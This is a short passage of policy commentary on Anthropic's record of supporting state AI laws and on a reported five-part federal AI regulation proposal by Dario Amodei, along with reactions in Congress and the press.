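Anthropic has the strongest record of supporting rules that would bind it, including SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois. Its support for SB 1047 was hesitant, and its leaked bill was much weaker than its public position. Its leaders may well be sincere about the danger and still want regulation that leaves them in charge of dealing with it.

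Amodei moved back towards stricter rules on 30 November, when he proposed a law with five parts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026): risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace overall. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should be "primarily" a floor, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect companies from lawsuits. This differs substantially from the October draft, though "most areas" leaves room for exceptions.

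Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that Amodei's call for regulation was poorly received outside Anthropic. But Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress in January, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks they could get a bill through Congress even if the White House objects. If they do, Anthropic will have to decide whether to support a bill it didn't write.
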